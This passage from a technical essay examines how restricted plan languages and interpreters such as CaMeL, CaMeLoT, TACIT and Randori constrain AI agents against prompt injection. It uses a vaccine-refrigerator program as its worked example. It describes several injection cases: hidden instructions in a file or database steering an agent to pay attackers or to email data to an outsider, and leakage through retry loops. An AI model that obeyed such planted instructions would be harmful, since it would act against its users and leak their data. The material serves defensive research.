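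Linux 5.17 added a simpler option, a loop function that counts its own passes and stops after at most about 8 million. eBPF Docs note that the verifier doesn't have to check each pass when a program uses this function. A plan language could do the same by offering a "repeat" instruction with a built-in maximum and no other kind of loop.

The verifier also has a version of the fourth check, in which a program's type limits the functions it can call and the data it can read. Under a similar rule, a refrigerator plan could read the thermometer but not the pharmacy's email.

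One eBPF program can pass control to another, which the verifier checks separately. Programmers often use this to split a program that is too complex to check in one piece. The complexity limit then applies to each part but not to the whole program. A limit on a plan's loops or planner calls should therefore cover everything the plan can start.

The verifier has to reject any program it can't show to be safe, and because no checker can settle every case, it rejects some harmless ones. The developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code so that it passes. Passing is also weak evidence that a program is useful or wise, since a program that discards every incoming network message can be safe for the kernel.

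### CaMeL's restricted interpreter

CaMeL protects AI assistants against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the assistant reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but can't use any tools. CaMeL's interpreter parses the program and runs it one instruction at a time, making every tool call itself.

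The programs are in a restricted form of Python with assignments, "if" statements and loops. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, report that this form excludes arbitrary "while" loops, which could run for ever, and uncontrolled "break" statements, which leave a loop early. A program can't define its own functions either, according to Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, so no function can call itself.

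*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that data from emails or web pages can therefore affect which of the program's branches the interpreter follows, but can't add a new branch. A program is a sensing loop while it runs.

CaMeL's interpreter also tags each value with its source and the people who may read it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or blocks the call. Bob's address comes from an email that an outsider could have written, so the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. Willison worries about this part of the design because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who are asked for approval too often start agreeing to everything.

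### The tasks that CaMeL lost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, with three attempts at each. With policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 18 with each model. Both versions used the restricted language, so the policies caused this loss, not the language's limits on loops and functions.

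Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 tasks and blocked at least 17 others. In 22 cases, the program ran but didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger planner would probably write fewer programs that do the wrong thing, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks blocked.

Some tasks don't suit this design because the steps are in the data. If a user asks an assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, the planner has to write the program before anyone has read the file. Garby and colleagues saw a model write a program with a branch for each available tool, so that the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policies off, an attacker's text in the file led to a harmful action in two trials. The file added no branches, but the existing ones already covered everything the assistant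 could do. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the branches allow together, even if the planner wrote all of them in advance.

Writing the whole plan in advance is even harder when an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. Its plans had 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half the steps were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt. The fallbacks helped. On one set of 60 tasks, a simpler version whose plans averaged 11.3 branches solved 11 tasks within three attempts, while the fuller version solved 35. The fuller version also had better planning instructions and a function for checking what was on the screen, so the extra branches may not explain the whole difference.

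Writing the complete plan in advance still led to far fewer solved tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks by looking at the screen after each action. When a planner wrote the plan first and Claude only reported what was on the screen, the system solved 31 of those tasks at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

Foerster and colleagues also tried a version based on Fides, a system that calls the planner for one step at a time but hides the contents of what the tools return. It solved 66.7% of the 60 tasks within five attempts, while the CaMeL version solved 65% with about one-sixteenth of the token overhead. Calling the planner often helps little if it can't see what the tools returned. In both versions, misleading content on a web page could still make the executor take the wrong branch of a plan.

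### Moving the checks before the run

CaMeL's interpreter checks policies at each tool call, so it may block a plan that is nearly finished. In the cold store, this would be a problem if it blocked a step just after the executor had taken the vaccines out of the refrigerator.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check before the plan runs. Their software, CaMeLoT, parses the plan and builds a model with a finite number of states. Each state records the current point in the plan, the tools already called and the origin of each value. A standard model checker then searches for any path that breaks a rule. Because the model allows a loop to continue or end after any pass, the check can reject safe plans.

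This method covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools that change something. Most of the others depend on facts that are unknown when the plan is written, such as who will have access to a shared file at the time of sending, so CaMeL still has to check them during the run.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the plan as a whole. In a test based on computer security, the rules included getting human approval before disconnecting a machine from the network, and eventually closing every incident report that the plan opened. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express. For the cold store, a similar rule could require every plan that starts a recurring job to cancel it later.

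If a plan fails, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planner, which can try again a limited number of times. This is a loop, but it doesn't let the plan respond to events, because the plan hasn't run yet.

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, removes most limits on form. It lets a model write programs in Scala, including functions that call themselves. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects it if it could use a file or network connection without permission, or pass protected data to something that might leak it. The model can see unprotected results and then write more code, so TACIT has a replanning loop. TACIT limits what a program can access, but not how long the program runs or how much it reacts to results. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT blocked 962 of 963 attacks, but in all four AgentDojo categories it completed fewer tasks than CaMeL did in its published results.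 For office tasks, it completed 53% against CaMeL's 81%.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when a plan calls another AI system. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three assistants, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. The first retrieved the applications from a database, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent the message. The second assistant's program put the summary in its written instructions to the third, whose planner treated everything in them as trustworthy. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached that planner, and the third assistant emailed the summary to an outsider as well as to the coworker.

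Their solution sends instructions and data separately, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant, and never with the separate channels. The systems completed fewer tasks as a result, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. A similar rule would suit calls where the planner doesn't need to read outside text. The plan would fix the wording of the question, and any outside text would travel separately.

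### Feedback that is easy to miss

An error is an observation. If a program tries to read a thermometer and fails, what it does next depends on that failure, whether or not its code contains an "if". A timeout is also an observation, because it shows that something took longer than expected. A retry combines a branch with a loop, since it repeats a step if the step failed. An audit that counts only "if" statements will miss all of these.

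Errors can also turn a sensing loop into a replanning loop. When one of CaMeL's programs fails, the planner can write another. Garby and colleagues point out that this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that traces data. The new program starts without any tags, even though it may depend on error messages from the previous attempt. CaMeL censors those messages to reduce the problem, but a policy blocking a program can still reveal one bit about private data, so twenty retries could reveal up to twenty. A fixed maximum on retries limits this leak.

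Retrying a live program can also repeat its actions. If a program sends a payment and then crashes, running it again may send the payment a second time.

Garby and colleagues deal with this by testing each program before it runs on the real account. Their assistant, Randori, writes a program, runs it with simulated tools and corrects errors until it works. With its security checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking attempts using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both involving a task in which the user had asked Randori to pay whatever a file specified. Testing doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Randori's programs can also mark certain outside data as trusted in advance. Without that option, Randori's score with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30.

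Errors with real-world causes, such as a broken sensor, can't be prevented in practice. Odersky and colleagues convert these errors into ordinary values, so that a failed step returns "failure" and the program continues. They treat early exits from loops and functions the same way. A plan language can go further by requiring each plan to specify what happens after each failure, so that the reviewer can see those branches.

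An instruction that the executor skips can also reveal information. Suppose a plan sets a variable called "warm" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if the temperature is above 6 °C. On a cool night the executor skips the change, but the "no" still shows that the store was cool. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags such a variable only if the change takes place, so the "no" would be untagged. A checker that examines both branches of the "if" before the plan runs can tag the variable in either case.

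### Auditing a program for the cold store

Suppose the planner generates this program to run overnight. The function that reads the thermometer returns "error" if it gets no reading within ten seconds, and the planner may return only 5, 15 or 25.

```
 1  for hour in range(10):
 2      temp = read_thermometer()
 3      if temp == "error":
 4          temp = read_thermometer()
 5      if temp == "error":
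 6          minutes = ask_planner(allowed=[5, 15, 25])
 7      elif temp > 6:
 8          minutes = 25
 9      elif temp < 4:
10          minutes = 5
11      else:
12          minutes = 15
13      run_compressor(minutes)
14      wait_until_next_hour()
15  schedule_job("email_log", every="day", at="07:00")
```

The program passes the first three checks. It uses only simple constructs, the loop has ten passes, and line 4 retries the reading once. Each pass has at most five actions (two readings, a planner call, a compressor run and a wait), so the program takes at most 10 × 5 + 1 = 51 actions.

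The text has four tests, on lines 3, 5, 7 and 9, but each pass has only three branch points where an observation can determine the next step. These come after the first reading, the second reading and the planner's answer. A run can therefore go through 30 branch points in a night.

To count the runs, assume for now that the planner always answers and only the thermometer can fail. If the first reading works, the compressor can run for 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The same three times are possible if only the second reading works, and again if both fail and the planner chooses. That makes nine possible sequences of actions per pass and 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, over the night's ten passes. Without the retry and the planner call, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

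Software can check this program easily, although nobody could read all 3.5 billion runs. Each pass sets the temperature and the running time afresh, so only the hour carries over to the next pass. A checker can therefore cover every run by following nine paths in each of the ten passes, 90 in all. If the program also kept a total of the warm readings, for example, the checker would have to consider each possible total separately.

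The fourth check finds two problems. The planner call on line 6 appears only once, but it is inside the loop, so the executor could make ten calls in a night. To enforce a limit of two, the interpreter would have to keep a counter. Line 15 schedules an email for every morning and never cancels it. If the pharmacy runs the program every evening, after 30 days it will get 30 emails every morning. The reviewer also has to read the job's code, because the name "email_log" doesn't show what the job does.

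Tracing the data shows that the thermometer and the planner can both affect how long the compressor runs. Neither appears to affect the email. But the program doesn't handle a planner that fails to answer. Line 6 would then cause an error, and the program would stop before reaching line 15. More seriously, the compressor would stay off until morning. This can happen in any of the ten passes, after any earlier sequence of events, and adds about 436 million runs to the total. Each of these runs ends with a broken thermometer and no answer from the planner, which is when the program most needs a sensible default to protect the vaccines.

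### Replaying the program

A reviewer can also look for feedback by replaying the program with different thermometer readings. Stand-ins for the thermometer and compressor supply readings from a list and record each action without carrying it out. The clock and the planner's answers have to stay the same in every replay, or the actions might differ for reasons unrelated to the readings.

Suppose every reading in the first replay is 5 °C. The program takes ten readings, runs the compressor for 15 minutes each hour and schedules the email. The reviewer then changes only the 02:00 reading.

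| Reading at 02:00 | What changes in the record |
|---|---|
| 5.5 °C | Nothing |
| 7 °C | The compressor runs for 25 minutes at 02:00 |
| 3 °C | The compressor runs for 5 minutes at 02:00 |
| Error, then 5 °C | The program takes one more reading |
| Error twice | The program takes one more reading and calls the planner, whose answer sets the running time |

Four of the five alterations reveal feedback. None changes anything after 03:00, since the program stores no data from one hour to the next. In a real refrigerator, a longer run at 02:00 would lower the later readings, but the replay keeps those readings fixed. Because the replay tests only the program, the reviewer would need a simulation to find out whether the corrections keep the vaccines at the right temperature.

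The first row shows the weakness of the method, since a reviewer who tried only 5.5 °C might conclude that the program ignores the thermometer. One difference between two replays proves that a plan uses feedback, but identical replays, however many there are, prove only that the readings tried made no difference. If the thermometer shows tenths of a degree from −10 to 30 °C, each reading has 402 possible results, including an error. A night with ten readings therefore has about 10²⁶ possible sequences of results, even without the retries.

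The reviewer can choose better readings for this program by looking at its text. Trying 3.9, 4.0, 6.0 and 6.1 °C, along with the errors, covers both sides of each condition. Choosing readings is harder when a condition combines several of them, because changing one at a time may never trigger it.

Tracing the data can prove, as replay can't, that a plan doesn't respond to sensor readings, errors or delays. The trace must show that none of them can influence an action, its timing or a test that leads to it. Computer scientists call the general property noninterference, which means that changing one set of inputs doesn't change a given set of results. Garby and colleagues proved a version of it for every program in their language, including programs that a model writes during a run, and checked the proof by computer. Their theorem still allows the protected data to affect whether a program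 finishes. The cold-store program has a gap of this kind, because a broken thermometer can lead to a crash that prevents the email.

Neither method checks what happens inside a primitive. If "run_compressor" contained a thermostat, the replay would record the same call every time, and a trace of the plan's text would not reveal the thermostat.

### The same night with one branch point

If the pharmacy allows only one branch point and no planner calls, the planner could write this instead:

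```
 1  for hour in range(6):
 2      run_compressor(15)
 3      wait_until_next_hour()
 4  temp = read_thermometer()
 5  if temp == "error": minutes = 15
 6  elif temp > 6: minutes = 25
 7  elif temp < 4: minutes = 5
 8  else: minutes = 15
 9  for hour in range(4):
10      run_compressor(minutes)
11      wait_until_next_hour()
12  email_log()
```

This is plan B with an email at the end. It takes one reading, at 02:00, and has three possible runs of 22 actions each. The email goes out once and leaves nothing running.

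The interpreter still needs a rule for other failures, such as a compressor that doesn't respond. If the rule is to sound an alarm and stop, a failure can end the run early at any of 39 points, 12 before the reading and nine on each of the three branches after it. The reviewer then has 42 runs to consider: the three normal runs, and 39 that start like a normal run and end in an alarm.

Like plan B, the shorter program responds late, or not at all, to an open door. It also can't retry a failed reading or ask for help. Less obviously, it can't stop correcting. If the store is at 7 °C at 02:00 because of a recent warm delivery, the compressor will run for 25 minutes in each of the next four hours, even if the temperature is back to normal by 03:00. The vaccines could end up too cold. The original program would have taken another reading at 03:00 and gone back to running the compressor for 15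 minutes.

One compromise keeps the hourly readings but removes the retry and the planner call. If a reading fails, the program sounds an alarm and runs the compressor for 15 minutes. Each pass then has four possible sequences of actions, so the ten passes in a night allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible runs. That is far more than three, but a checker needs to follow only 40 paths, and the pharmacist can understand the rule in a minute. For a refrigerator full of vaccines, this is probably better than the program with one branch point.
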